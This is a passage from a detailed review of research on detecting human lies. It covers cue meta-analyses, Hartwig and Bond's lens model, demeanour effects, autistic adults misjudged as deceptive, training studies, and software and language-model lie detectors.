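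Some of the evidence supports them. Of the 26 best-studied cues, eight were significant, and the effects for six of those eight varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so one average does not describe every situation. Effects were also stronger for motivated senders and for lies about transgressions, which fits their argument.

But Hartwig and Bond found no such advantage in a 2014 meta-analysis of studies that predicted lying from several cues together. Levine reports that prediction was no better when senders were more motivated or when they spoke to another person. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that combined cues differ from the single cues in the 2003 meta-analysis. The distinction is fair, and pitch on its own may well rise with motivation. But it does little to strengthen their wider case, because they recommend combining cues and cite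 Hartwig and Bond's results in support. They also suggest that recent studies of combined cues succeeded partly because they used realistic interviews, which is hard to reconcile with a meta-analysis in which live conversation made no difference.

Lies told by murderers test the effect of high stakes more directly. In 2012, Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied televised appeals for the return of missing relatives, some made by people who had killed the relative. They identified four cues to the deceptive appeals, including a raised eyebrow, a smile and fewer words. Matsumoto and Wilson count this work among their evidence that facial expressions reveal high-stakes lies. But UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that the findings did not carry over when ten Brinke later tried to apply them to new cases. The stakes were very high, so low stakes cannot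 explain the failure.

Matsumoto and Wilson make a stronger case about the face. The 2003 meta-analysis included codes such as brow raising and facial pleasantness, but it did not test whether expressions of particular emotions, such as fear or disgust, separate liars from truth-tellers. It also could not test microexpressions, very brief expressions that supposedly reveal an emotion the person is trying to hide, because no peer-reviewed study had yet examined their link with deception. The early tests that followed counted only expressions lasting up to one twenty-fifth of a second as microexpressions, and their results were inconclusive. In one of them, microexpressions made up only 2 percent of all expressions.

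In 2018, Matsumoto and Hwang tried longer time limits. They staged short checkpoint interviews with people who did or did not have a malicious plan, and counted negative expressions lasting up to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 seconds. Expressions shorter than 0.2 seconds were very rare, but with each of the three longer limits the counts differed between liars and truth-tellers. Liars also showed more of these expressions on questions that required a lie than on questions they could answer honestly, while truth-tellers showed no such increase.

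This design compares people with themselves, which is a strength because it allows for those who are naturally expressive. The choice of limit is a weakness, since half a second is more than twelve times the original limit. The agreement between the three longer limits is less impressive than it seems, because every expression under 0.3 seconds also counts towards the 0.4 and 0.5 second totals. An independent replication with one limit fixed in advance would be a much stronger test.

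It is also unclear why such expressions would appear. In one of Matsumoto and Hwang's mock-crime experiments, liars and truth-tellers reported equally heightened emotions, but in another the two groups differed. Matsumoto and Wilson argue that stress cannot explain any difference in behaviour when both groups feel it equally. That is correct, but it also weakens the explanation that liars give themselves away because they feel more emotion.

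Even if averages hide valid cues, a judge has to know which cue applies. If a behaviour had an effect of 0.5 in half of all situations and −0.5 in the other half, its average effect would be zero. A judge could use it to reach about 60 percent accuracy if they knew which kind of situation they were in, but would otherwise be guessing.

Cues do change direction in this way. Levine and colleagues coded eight cues in recordings of two senders, each of whom told four truths and four lies. Four cues differed significantly between the truths and the lies, with effects of 0.20 to 0.35, but all four differences were in the opposite direction from those in earlier research. The two senders differed far more from each other, on seven of the eight cues and by up to 2.72 standard deviations. Each sender's behaviour also varied from one truth to the next and from one lie to the next. Two people are too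 few to show how common such reversals are, but a judge who had learned the average pattern from previous studies would have misread both senders.

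## Why judges fail: comparing the signs people use with the signs liars show

Weak cues make lies hard to spot, but judges could be making it harder by watching for the wrong things. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tried to measure how much each problem contributes. Teaching judges the right cues should help a lot if they rely on the wrong ones, but it can achieve little if there are few good cues to learn.

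### What people say they look for

Surveys seem to support the idea that judges fail because they rely on the wrong cues. The Global Deception Research Team (2006), in *A World of Lies*, asked 20 men and 20 women in each of 58 countries how they could tell when people were lying. The 2,320 participants, mostly university students, gave 11,157 answers, which coders sorted into 103 beliefs.

Averted gaze was the most common answer, mentioned by about 64 percent of people, compared with 28 percent for nervousness, which came second. It was the leading belief in 51 of the 58 countries. It was least common in the United Arab Emirates, where 20 percent of people still mentioned it unprompted. The team then asked new participants in 63 countries specific questions, and 72 percent said that liars avoid eye contact. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, a 2020 review,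 cites a survey in which 73 percent of 99 British police officers named gaze aversion. In the worldwide survey, only 0.33 percent of answers mentioned the sender's situation or motives.

People often have little insight into how they reach a judgment. Someone who doubts a story may explain the doubt afterwards with a familiar theory about shifty eyes. So although eye contact is practically the same in lies and truths, we can't conclude that people fail because they watch the eyes. To find out what judges respond to, researchers have to compare their judgments with the senders' measured behaviour.

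### The lens model

Hartwig and Bond made this comparison with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments about things people cannot observe directly. A doctor, for example, has to judge from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. The cues stand between the hidden fact and the judge, like a lens between an object and the eye.

Each cue has two correlations, one with whether the sender is actually lying (its validity) and one with whether judges believe the sender is lying (its utilisation). The number of details a sender gives has a validity of −.20 and a utilisation of −.37. Both are negative because lies contain fewer details and judges are more suspicious of senders who give fewer. Judges are right about the direction of this cue but respond to it more strongly than its validity justifies.

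Judges probably combine several cues, so the model also has an equation for cues taken together:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

All four quantities are correlations:

- Accuracy is the correlation between whether senders are lying and whether judges think they are.
- Predictability of lying shows how much the cues reveal. A researcher uses multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the best weight for each cue, to predict which statements are lies. The predictions are then compared with the facts.
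- Predictability of judgments comes from the same procedure, except that the researcher predicts what the judges will say. It is low if judges use the cues inconsistently or respond to something the researcher did not measure.
- Match is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if the statements that look most like lies on the cues are also the ones that judges should find most suspicious, and 0 if the two sets of predictions are unrelated.

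If judges fail because they use the wrong cues, the signs they rely on should match poorly with the signs liars show, but if they fail because there are few good cues, behaviour should be a poor predictor of lying.

### What judges respond to

Hartwig and Bond first looked at single cues. They found 128 reports, covering 4,638 senders and 18,837 judges, that related judgments to senders' behaviour, appearance or manner. Researchers had studied 66 cues in more than one sample of senders, including general impressions as well as specific behaviours. In the table, a negative correlation means that people who showed more of a cue were less likely to be judged deceptive, or less likely to be lying.

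| Cue or impression | Correlation with being judged deceptive | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | −.15 | .00 |
| Number of details | −.37 | −.20 |
| Pleasant face | −.44 | −.05 |
| Plausibility | −.47 | −.11 |
| Ambivalence | .49 | .19 |
| Competence | −.59 | −.02 |

Eye contact was more weakly correlated with judgments of deception than most of the 66 cues, whose median correlation, ignoring sign, was .25. Gaze aversion, which some researchers coded separately, had a slightly stronger correlation of .28, but 30 cues were still stronger. Judges were much more suspicious of people who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or whose stories sounded implausible, and were more inclined to believe people with baby faces (r = −.37).

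These correlations do not prove that seeming incompetent causes disbelief. Someone who likes a speaker may rate them as both competent and honest, because both are favourable impressions, whereas the time a speaker spends looking at the interviewer is a physical measurement. The comparison therefore somewhat exaggerates the difference between eye contact and competence. However, in 56 of the 153 samples, researchers told senders to show or avoid a particular behaviour, and those experiments do test cause and effect.

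Hartwig and Bond then compared how strongly each cue was related to judgments of lying with how strongly it was related to actual lying, using the 57 cues that had data on both. The two were correlated at .59, so the cues that judges associate most strongly with lying tend to be the better indicators of it. But judges overreact to them. Ignoring direction, the average strength of a cue was .25 for judgments and only .09 for actual lying. The difference was statistically significant for 22 cues, all of which were more strongly related to judgments than to lying. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably interpreted in the wrong direction.

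Competence is a partial exception to this favourable picture. Of all the cues, it was the most strongly related to judgments, but it had almost no relationship with lying. But the estimate for lying comes from only 90 senders, so the true correlation could easily be .2 higher or lower.

The figures for judgments and for lying came largely from different studies, which could have distorted the comparison. Hartwig and Bond therefore repeated it within 25 samples of senders that had both kinds of figures. The pooled correlation between utilisation and validity rose to .72, although it ranged from −.68 to .97 in individual samples. Judges were also more accurate in samples where utilisation matched validity more closely.

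### Which weakness costs the most

To apply the lens equation, Hartwig and Bond needed studies that had combined at least two cues. In 59 samples, with 3,428 senders, the cues predicted lying with an average correlation of .36. In 30 samples, they predicted judgments with an average correlation of .63. For accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used a correlation of .21 from the collection that produced the 54 percent average. The equation then gives a match of .93:

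.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Predictability of lying is the smallest of the three factors, so it limits accuracy most. The table shows what the equation implies if one or more factors improve and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Accuracy (r) |
|---|---|
| No change | .21 |
| Perfect match | .23 |
| Perfectly predictable judgments | .33 |
| Perfect match and perfectly predictable judgments | .36 |
| Lying as predictable as other things people judge (.80) | .47 |

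Even judges who weighted every cue correctly and never wavered would reach only .36. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for single cues, that corresponds to an effect size of 0.77 and about 65 percent accuracy when half the statements are lies. (The present .21 would correspond to about 58 percent on the same assumptions. It is higher than 54 percent because, like Bond and DePaulo's effect size, it is a flattering measure of how well one judge does with one statement.)

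The .80 in the last row comes from Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 review of 249 lens-model studies of judgments about things other than lying. Average accuracy in those studies was .56. The judgments were somewhat more predictable than judgments of lying, at .81, but the match was lower, at .80. People judging lies therefore seem to choose their cues at least as well as people making other judgments. They do worse mainly because the cues carry so little information about lying.

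Hartwig and Bond conclude that people's intuition is better than their stated theories about lying, and that training people to use valid cues can help only a little. They recommend increasing the differences between how liars and truth-tellers behave, for example by asking better questions.

### Doubts about the match

The match of .93 is less certain than the other numbers in the equation. Hartwig and Bond could not calculate it in individual studies, so they divided .21 by the product of .36 and .63. The equation therefore had to balance, and any error in those three numbers affects the match. The three numbers also come from different sets of studies. Using medians from the same studies instead of weighted averages, .46 for lying and .61 for judgments, lowers the match to .75. One sentence in the paper gives .34 and .61 instead of .36 and .63, apparently by mistake. Those values would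 make the match 1.01, which is impossible for a correlation.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. Suppose that liars' voices have a faint quality that judges hear but no researcher has measured. Some senders would then be lying more often than the measured cues predict, and judges would also suspect those same senders more than the cues predict. The errors would be correlated, and the full equation needs an extra term:

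accuracy = (L × J × match) + C × √(1 − L²) × √(1 − J²)

Here L is the predictability of lying, J is the predictability of judgments and C is the correlation between the errors. With L = .36 and J = .63, the extra term is about .72 × C. Hartwig and Bond knew of no study that had reported C for judgments of deception, so they borrowed a range of .02 to .06 from Karelaia and Hogarth. The extra term then accounts for .014 to .043 of the .21, and the match falls to between .86 and .73.

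C would have to be about .13, more than twice the top of the borrowed range, for the match to drop as low as .5. That seems unlikely when judges see only a short clip of a stranger, but it would be quite possible if they knew something about the facts, because the measured cues would not include that knowledge. The .36 ceiling likewise applies only to judges who have only those cues.

Another objection, from Levine, is that cues occur together, so treating them as independent in a lens model may violate statistical assumptions and produce misleading results. This applies most clearly to the comparison of 57 separate cues. Eye contact and gaze aversion are nearly the same behaviour, and the list includes several kinds of fidgeting, so the correlation of .59 rests on fewer than 57 independent pieces of evidence. The objection is weaker against the figures of .36 and .63, because multiple regression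 allows for overlap between cues. A simple multiple regression can still miss cases where a cue's meaning depends on what accompanies it. For example, a smile might mean something different in a nervous person than in a relaxed one.

These doubts do not show that relying on the wrong cues is the main reason for low accuracy. A match of .73 would still be substantial, and the highest accuracy judges can reach using the measured cues does not depend on the match. Levine also accepts Hartwig and Bond's finding that people tend to rely more on the more useful cues.

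### A few transparent liars

Levine himself proposes that most people lie fairly well, but a small minority lie so badly that they usually give themselves away. In his account, these poor liars raise judges' accuracy above chance, but only slightly because there are few of them. Averages across cues can hide such differences between senders.

The idea that a few liars are obvious can fit the data. Suppose that 13 percent of liars are obvious to everybody, and that judges believe 61 percent of all other senders, whether or not they are lying. Judges would then be right about 61 percent of the truths. They would catch the obvious 13 percent of liars and 39 percent of the rest, or 47 percent of all liars. Bond and DePaulo found these averages. But the same averages would also result if every liar were very slightly easier to doubt than a truth-teller, so testing the theory requires evidence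 about individual senders.

Several researchers have argued that senders deserve more attention. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, complain that experimenters usually say little about how they chose their recordings, as if all lies were equally easy to detect. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, a 2018 paper on lies in native and foreign languages, suggests that judges who scored highly in some earlier studies may have done so because the senders they watched were easy to read.

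Most experiments cannot separate the effect of a person who is easy to judge from that of a single statement that is easy to judge. Volz and colleagues (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, did so by using several statements from each person and analysing more than 45,000 judgments. Some statements were much easier to classify than others, and these differences accounted for 21 percent of the variation. The people who made the statements did not differ in how easy they were to classify overall. This counts against the idea that a few people are consistently easy to judge, though a person may still tell one lie that is easy to detect and several that are not.

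### People whose demeanour misrepresents them

The results of Volz and colleagues fit better with the other half of Levine's explanation, which is that some people seem honest and others seem dishonest whatever they say. Suppose judges believe one sender 80 percent of the time, whether she is lying or not. They will be right about 80 percent of her truths but only 20 percent of her lies, an average of 50 percent. If they believe another sender only 30 percent of the time, they will be right about 30 percent of his truths and 70 percent of his lies, which also averages 50 percent, so neither sender is easier to read overall. Volz and colleagues found this kind of pattern, in which the same sender's truths and lies differed in how easy they were to detect.

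Levine calls honest people who seem sincere and liars who seem shifty "matched" senders. Smooth liars and awkward honest people are mismatched. If judges believed a sincere-seeming woman 75 percent of the time and a shifty-seeming man 25 percent of the time, whether or not they were lying, an experimenter who showed only her truths and his lies would find 75 percent accuracy. Showing only her lies and his truths would reduce accuracy to 25 percent, even though the judges were using the same impressions.

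*To Catch a Liar* (Communication Currents, 2009) describes the almost 300 recordings of truthful and deceptive interactions that Levine's laboratory had built up by then, and reports that subtle differences in communication style could greatly affect accuracy. In experiments published in 2011, Levine and colleagues tested the effects of demeanour. They identified 11 behaviours and impressions that together make a person seem sincere, and showed that accuracy can fall reliably below chance. According to Levine, audiences in different cultures largely agree about who seems honest, but their judgements have little to do with who is honest. Other researchers need Levine's permission to use the index of honest demeanour, which makes independent checks harder.

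Demeanour also helps explain how judges can choose reasonable cues and still do badly. Suppose liars sound slightly more hesitant than truth-tellers on average, but people differ far more in how hesitant they always sound. A judge who distrusts hesitation is using a valid cue, but will mostly be reacting to the speaker's habitual manner. Levine therefore expects intuition to work well with matched senders and badly with mismatched ones, which makes Hartwig and Bond's favourable view of intuition true only on average.

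### Honest autistic adults

Autistic people are an important test of this account because some avoid eye contact, make repetitive movements or converse in unusual ways. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* notes that many such behaviours overlap with what police officers, judges and jurors treat as signs of deception.

Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults. Each had been alone in a room with an envelope containing $20, and an interviewer then asked whether they had taken the money. All of them truthfully denied it. The researchers recruited 1,410 people online to watch one video each. About half rated how deceptive the person seemed, on a scale from 2 to 12, and the others rated credibility.

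Judges rated the autistic adults as more deceptive by an average of 0.86 points, although everyone was telling the truth. Lim and colleagues expected five behaviours, including gaze aversion and repetitive movements, to explain the higher ratings, but none of them did. The autistic group looked away 35 percent of the time and the other group 29 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges cited gaze aversion more often than any other reason for their deception ratings, with 28 percent mentioning it, yet how long a person looked away did not predict those ratings once the researchers controlled for other behaviours. Hartwig and Bond found the same gap between judges' stated and actual reasons.

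The judges evidently noticed something, since trainee psychologists who did not know the diagnoses also rated the autistic adults as more likely to have a condition of some kind. Lim and colleagues suspect a subtle combination of behaviours, which would fit Levine's view of demeanour, but they did not identify it. With only about 30 people in each group, they could also have missed modest effects of single behaviours. Autism may not account for the whole difference, because the non-autistic adults were all university students and more of them were women (about half, compared with fewer than a third of the autistic adults).

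The setting may matter as well. In an earlier study by Maras, Crane and colleagues, mock jurors considered autistic and non-autistic witnesses equally credible. Those witnesses described a simulated first-aid incident without an interviewer and had no obvious reason to lie.

Lim and colleagues then told the judges that each person was autistic and asked them to rate that person again. The gap in perceived deception shrank to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. This background knowledge seems to have given judges an innocent explanation for what had struck them as odd. However, the judges heard this about everyone, including the people who were not autistic, so the experiment does not show exactly what would happen if only an autistic witness disclosed a diagnosis in court.

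## Whether cue knowledge transfers to new statements: training and software tests

Hartwig and Bond's lens equation implies that teaching judges better cues should raise their accuracy only slightly. Training experiments test this by comparing judges who have been taught a set of cues with judges who have had no lesson. This comparison is weak because any lesson on lying, whatever its content, may make people concentrate harder or become more suspicious.

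### Placebo training

In 2005, Levine and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a placebo group, as in a drug trial. One group of judges learned four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, the placebo group learned four that it had found to be unrelated, and a third group had no training. The placebo group did better than the untrained group, and the group that had learned the cues linked to lying did worst. Levine recalls finding the results inexplicable at first.

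This happened because the recordings showed the two senders whose cues reversed the usual pattern, so three of the four "valid" cues indicated the wrong answer to anyone who applied the lesson.

In a later condition, the researchers chose the cues by coding the test recordings, so the valid-training group learned cues that separated the lies from the truths in the test. Untrained judges got 50 percent right, the placebo group 56 percent and the valid-training group 58 percent. Most of the eight-point gain therefore came with any training, and knowing the right cues added two points. Even that small benefit needed information that nobody has in practice, because a detective cannot measure a suspect's lies beforehand to find out which cues will reveal them.

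Both kinds of training made judges more suspicious. Trained judges called more statements lies than untrained judges did (d = 0.81), and their accuracy improved only for lies. Suspicion alone doesn't fully explain the placebo group's six-point gain, because half the statements were lies, so indiscriminately calling more of them lies would not raise overall accuracy. Closer attention may also have helped. The recordings featured only two senders, so the size of the placebo effect could be peculiar to those recordings.

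### What training achieves on average

Three meta-analyses of training studies, published in 2003, 2012 and 2014, found that training significantly improves accuracy. In the first, by Frank and Feeley, trained judges averaged 58 percent and untrained judges 54 percent (d = 0.41). Driskell's 2012 analysis found a slightly larger effect of 0.50. Because the comparisons are with untrained judges, these effects include any gain that a placebo lesson would also have produced.

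In averages Levine cites, trained judges were more suspicious than untrained ones and also slightly better at telling lies from truths. Untrained judges called 49 percent of lies and 42 percent of truths deceptive, a gap of 7 points. Trained judges called 55 percent of lies and 44 percent of truths deceptive, a gap of 11. Levine suspects that training makes people more cynical instead of more discerning, and notes that accuracy rose for lies but fell from 58 to 56 percent for truths. The 2014 meta-analysis, by Hauch and colleagues, also found gains only for lies.

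Whether that helps depends on the base rate of lies. These figures imply that overall accuracy rises from about 53.5 to 55.5 percent when half the statements are lies, but falls from about 57 to 56 percent when one in ten is a lie.

Hauch and colleagues also found that training in verbal content worked better than training in nonverbal cues. This fits the evidence that the number of details is a better indicator than any visible cue. The finding doesn't settle whether judges should count cues or assess meaning, because training in verbal content can teach either.

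### What people already know about verbal cues

Another way to test the value of cue knowledge is to ask people what they believe and see whether the better-informed are better judges. *I Told You So!* describes an experiment in which participants considered 17 verbal cues, such as coherence, spontaneous corrections and information about place, before judging any statements. For each cue, they answered that liars show it more than truth-tellers, less, or equally, or that they did not know. The researchers compared the answers with earlier research, which supported ten of the cues.

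Participants got 5.5 of the 17 right on average, slightly fewer than the 5.7 expected from picking at random among the three substantive answers. For example, most people expected liars to correct themselves more often, although the research suggests they do so less often.

Each participant then judged eight short accounts of a bad experience, four of them invented. Participants with more accurate beliefs rated truthful accounts as slightly more credible (r = .136), but they did not rate invented accounts as less credible (r = .009). When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the correlation between accurate beliefs and correctly identifying truths was similar in size but not statistically significant (r = .119), and there was again no link for lies. A 2017 study by two of the same researchers found the same pattern, with a correlation of .19 for truths.

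The researchers suggest that most of the supported verbal cues are signs of honesty, so a person who knows them can recognise a typical true account, whereas invented accounts vary more. That is plausible, but a correlation of .136 accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Participants as a group also showed no above-chance accuracy for cue knowledge to explain. They correctly classified 59 percent of truths and 38 percent of lies, an average of just under 50 percent. Because few participants knew the supported cues, the experiment is a weak test of what a well-informed judge could do.

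### Strong cues in every study, but not the same ones

Although cues are weak, researchers in published experiments have not had trouble using them to tell lies from truths. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) pooled 144 samples of senders, covering 26,866 statements. For each sample, researchers had used multiple regression or a similar method to predict which statements were lies, combining at least two cues and on average about eleven.

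The predictions had an average multiple correlation of R = .52 with actual lying. (R works like r, but it measures several cues together and cannot be negative.) By the same bell-curve conversion as before, this is about 73 percent accuracy. Much of this came from the strongest single cue in each study, which had an average correlation of .43 with lying. That is equivalent to a d of 0.95, about three times the 2003 estimate for details.

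No individual cue comes close to 0.95 across studies, so a cue that is strong in one experiment must usually be weak, absent or reversed in the next. Researchers who used many cues predicted lying no better than those who used a few, and the mix of visible, vocal and verbal cues made no significant difference. The last result is hard to reconcile with the advice to listen instead of watch. It suggests that almost any set of cues will contain something that works in a given study.

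### Overfitting

Levine attributes the puzzle largely to overfitting, which happens when a statistical method treats accidental features of one dataset as if they were general. He gives the example of a researcher who codes ten cues in 100 interviews. Suppose half of the interviewees are lying and none of the cues is related to deception. By chance, the liars will still blink a little more, pause a little less and use slightly longer words. The regression gives each cue the weight that best fits these chance differences. It will typically produce an R of about .31, which looks like 63 percent accuracy.

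The researcher then applies the same weights to 100 new interviews. The liars in these interviews have no reason to blink more or pause less, so accuracy will average 50 percent. This result reveals the error because the weights were not fitted to the new interviews, where a real cue would still have worked.

Smaller samples lead to more overfitting. Hartwig and Bond's samples contained 64 senders on average. At that size, ten cues unrelated to lying would typically give an R of about .39, so a good part of the R of .52 could be due to chance.

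Hartwig and Bond recognised this and used a standard formula to estimate how well the weights would work on new statements. The formula reduced the correlation from .52 to .42, which corresponds to 67.9 percent accuracy. (Levine's review pairs the 67.9 percent with the unreduced .52.) This estimate is a calculation, not a test on new statements, and it depends heavily on the study size used in the formula. With the collection's averages of 64 senders and 10.6 cues, the formula gives a correlation of only about .24, or 60 percent accuracy. The higher estimate seems to reflect a few very large samples, one of which contained 8,406 utterances by just 32 speakers.

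The formula also assumes that the new statements come from the same sort of people in the same sort of situation. A cue that is real in one setting can fail in another. Suppose students who deny cheating give shorter answers when they lie, while people who invent a holiday prepare long stories. A rule that short answers are deceptive would work for more students denying cheating but fail for the holiday stories. Testing on new statements from the same dataset therefore guards against patterns that arose by chance, but only a different dataset can show whether the rule works in other settings.

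Hartwig and Bond also note that their statistical approach needs a large collection of truths and lies from similar situations, with the lies already identified, and that someone questioning a single suspect seldom has such a collection.

### Software that classifies written statements

Computer scientists have run both kinds of test on a far larger scale than psychologists. They give software statements labelled as true or deceptive, let it find patterns that separate the two, and then measure how well it classifies other statements. The trained software, called a model, can combine thousands of features of wording and apply them without tiring, so it should be better than a person at using any verbal cue that exists.

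Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of this work. Pooled accuracy across 3,653 models was 74.4 percent, adjusted to a setting where half the statements are lies. Researchers had tested only 24 percent of the models on independent data. More advanced methods brought little improvement. With other differences held constant, predicted accuracy was 78.7 percent for large language models and 79.9 percent for much simpler statistical models.

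The same kind of adjustment gives the best available estimate of transfer for text. Predicted accuracy was 81.1 percent when researchers tested a model on statements held back from its own dataset, and 76.4 percent when they tested it on a different dataset. The adjustment raises accuracy figures overall, so these two can be compared with each other but not with the 74.4 percent. The drop of less than five points is much smaller than Levine's argument would suggest, and it is serious evidence that some verbal patterns transfer to new datasets.

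It is less clear how far cue knowledge transfers between different kinds of lie. Two datasets of fake reviews count as different even though they involve the same kind of lie, and 42 percent of the reports studied fake reviews. Transfer from fake restaurant reviews to fake hotel reviews is useful to a website, but it is little evidence that the same cues would help police detect lies. The comparison is also mostly between different models in different studies, and researchers chose what to test them on.

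Some of the patterns may not concern lying. In a widely used dataset of hotel reviews, the truthful reviews came from genuine sources, while other people wrote the deceptive ones to order. A model could separate these by learning how paid writers differ from travellers. Only 12 percent of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Predicted accuracy was 62.0 percent for offline experiments, such as laboratory interviews, and 80.5 percent for online ones, though the offline figure has a wide margin of error. Loconte and colleagues think the larger amount of data available online may explain the difference.

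Uneven base rates are also a problem for software. When 90 percent of the statements in a dataset belonged to one category, predicted accuracy was 83.6 percent, lower than the 90 percent a program would have scored by always choosing the more common category.

### A dataset designed to remove the shortcuts

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that earlier successes came mainly from how researchers had collected their data. They built three new collections of written arguments, two in German and one in English. Participants argued for a statement they were given and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. For example, someone who believes the Sun goes round the Earth would be deceptive if they argued that the Earth goes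 round the Sun.

In these collections, the usual verbal cues had negligible correlations with deception. The researchers tried simple models based on counted features, more complex trained models and large language models. Several did well on established datasets, but they consistently performed near chance on the new ones. Some cues reached statistical significance in the older datasets, but they were weak and differed from one dataset to the next. Hartwig and Bond's collection shows the same pattern.

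A fair objection is that arguing for an assigned position resembles a school debate more than a lie. The writer did not have to invent an experience, so cues based on memory, such as sights, sounds and places, had little chance to appear. The study therefore does not refute the use of such cues in accounts of events, though it is evidence against the idea that deceptive intent leaves a general mark on language.

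### Software that watches and listens

Video gives software access to the face and voice, which are central to Ekman's theory. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, trained models on sound, facial movements, gaze and signs of emotion. When they trained and tested a model on the same dataset, the best accuracy was 75.8 percent for clips from real trials, and 59.4 and 57.6 percent for two laboratory datasets. When they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, the best average accuracy was 58.6 percent.

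Newer methods have improved accuracy on the datasets they were trained on much more than accuracy on new ones. A system described in *DecepGPT* (2026) reached 87.8 percent on the courtroom clips, but averaged 60.1 percent across tests that each used a dataset left out of its training. None of those tests used the courtroom clips, so the gap between the two figures reflects harder material as well as poor transfer.

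Software can also score well on the courtroom dataset without detecting lies. The dataset has 121 clips of 56 people, so software may learn to recognise a speaker unless researchers keep all of that person's clips in either the training set or the test set. The labels come from trial outcomes, and the clips include statements by people who were later exonerated. Footage of an exonerated person may look and sound different from footage of a defendant for reasons unrelated to lying.

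*SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an open contest in which 21 teams trained video and audio systems on the trial clips and two laboratory datasets to classify statements from other sources. The winning team scored 62.4 percent. The organisers did not report the proportion of lies in the final test, so it is unclear how much better that is than guessing.

In these tests, software was around 60 percent accurate on video from datasets it was not trained on, a few points above the human average. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the face and voice contain strong, general signs of lying that people fail to notice. The results are weaker evidence about police interviews, because researchers have few recordings of interviews in which they know whether the person lied.

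### Language models as judges

Large language models can also judge a statement without labelled examples, much as a person does in the standard experiment. On average they show a truth bias, but its size varies widely between models. In *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three sets of instructions. Models designed to work through a problem in steps classified 59 percent of the reviews as true on average, compared with 71 percent for other models. Individual models ranged from 45 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 91 percent (GPT-4.1).

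One of these models, OpenAI's o3, classified 74.5 percent of the reviews correctly when the instructions raised the possibility of deception, far above the human average. But the reviews have been in circulation since 2011, so the model's training text may have included them and their labels. The result also covers only one kind of statement, and the reviews were collected with the flaw already described.

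Velutharambath and colleagues found that language models classified most of the study's belief-based arguments as truthful, and that larger models had the same bias. When prompted to reason step by step, the models were instead biased towards classifying arguments as deceptive. Their explanations often used factual correctness as a sign of honesty, which doesn't help detect a writer who argues for a true statement without believing it.

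Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether knowledge of deception research would help a language model judge statements. They chose seven theories or approaches, including Ekman's leakage theory, interpersonal deception theory, truth-default theory and the verifiability approach, which expects honest people to give more details that others can check. Where possible, each theory's developers or close experts selected its main publications. Software then searched these for the six passages most relevant to each statement and gave them to the model before it judged.

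Four language models judged 700 statements from five datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Accuracy was 54.5 percent with the extra passages and 54.6 percent without them, almost exactly the human average. Adding the literature therefore made no difference, but the instructions in both conditions already set out the theory's main principles, so the experiment did not test how the models would have done with no theory at all.

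The choice of theory had a modest effect on accuracy. Average accuracy ranged from 50.9 percent with interpersonal deception theory to 58.8 percent with an approach that looks for details and complications (events that make a story less simple). The effect on bias was much larger. The models called 32 percent of statements true with the verifiability approach and 88 percent with truth-default theory. Training has a similar effect on many human judges, changing how often they suspect a lie more than it improves their accuracy.

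Performance also depended on the dataset. On the cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30 to 73 percent, depending on the theory. Scores near 30 percent could mean that the recommended cues pointed the wrong way, as they did in the 2005 training experiment, but they could also have a simpler cause. Markowitz and Levine used every available statement from the smaller datasets. If these held unequal numbers of truths and lies, a strong bias toward judging statements as truths or as lies could push accuracy well above or below 50 percent, even if no cues were used.

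Levine, whose own theory was among the seven, did not help build the systems or assess the results. Using transcripts put Ekman's theory at a disadvantage because they omit facial expressions. It also put truth-default theory at a disadvantage because transcripts leave no way to gather evidence or obtain a confession. The four language models did not include the most capable ones available by late 2026, so 54.5 percent is not an upper limit for the technology.

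Even a verbal pattern that works on new statements may stop working once liars know about it. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) found that rewriting lies to suit a particular detector cut its accuracy from 64 to 51 percent, while rewriting them to persuade human readers left it at 63 percent. Fooling the detector therefore required some knowledge of how it worked, which is fairly easy to get when researchers publish the cues they use.

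## Making cues stronger: judging detail and questioning that makes lying harder

Training courses often teach several cues and leave the judge to combine them. One system, the Aberdeen Report Judgement Scales, has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead told people to judge only how detailed a statement was, because truths usually contain more detail than lies. These people separated lies from truths clearly better than chance, while people who judged honesty directly did not. This is probably the best recent evidence that a cue can help an ordinary judge.

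### One cue and a cut-off

The judges rated detail by impression instead of counting individual details. They considered how fully a statement described people, places, actions, objects and times, and how complete and concrete it seemed. They used detail only as a cue and did not consider whether any of the statement was true.

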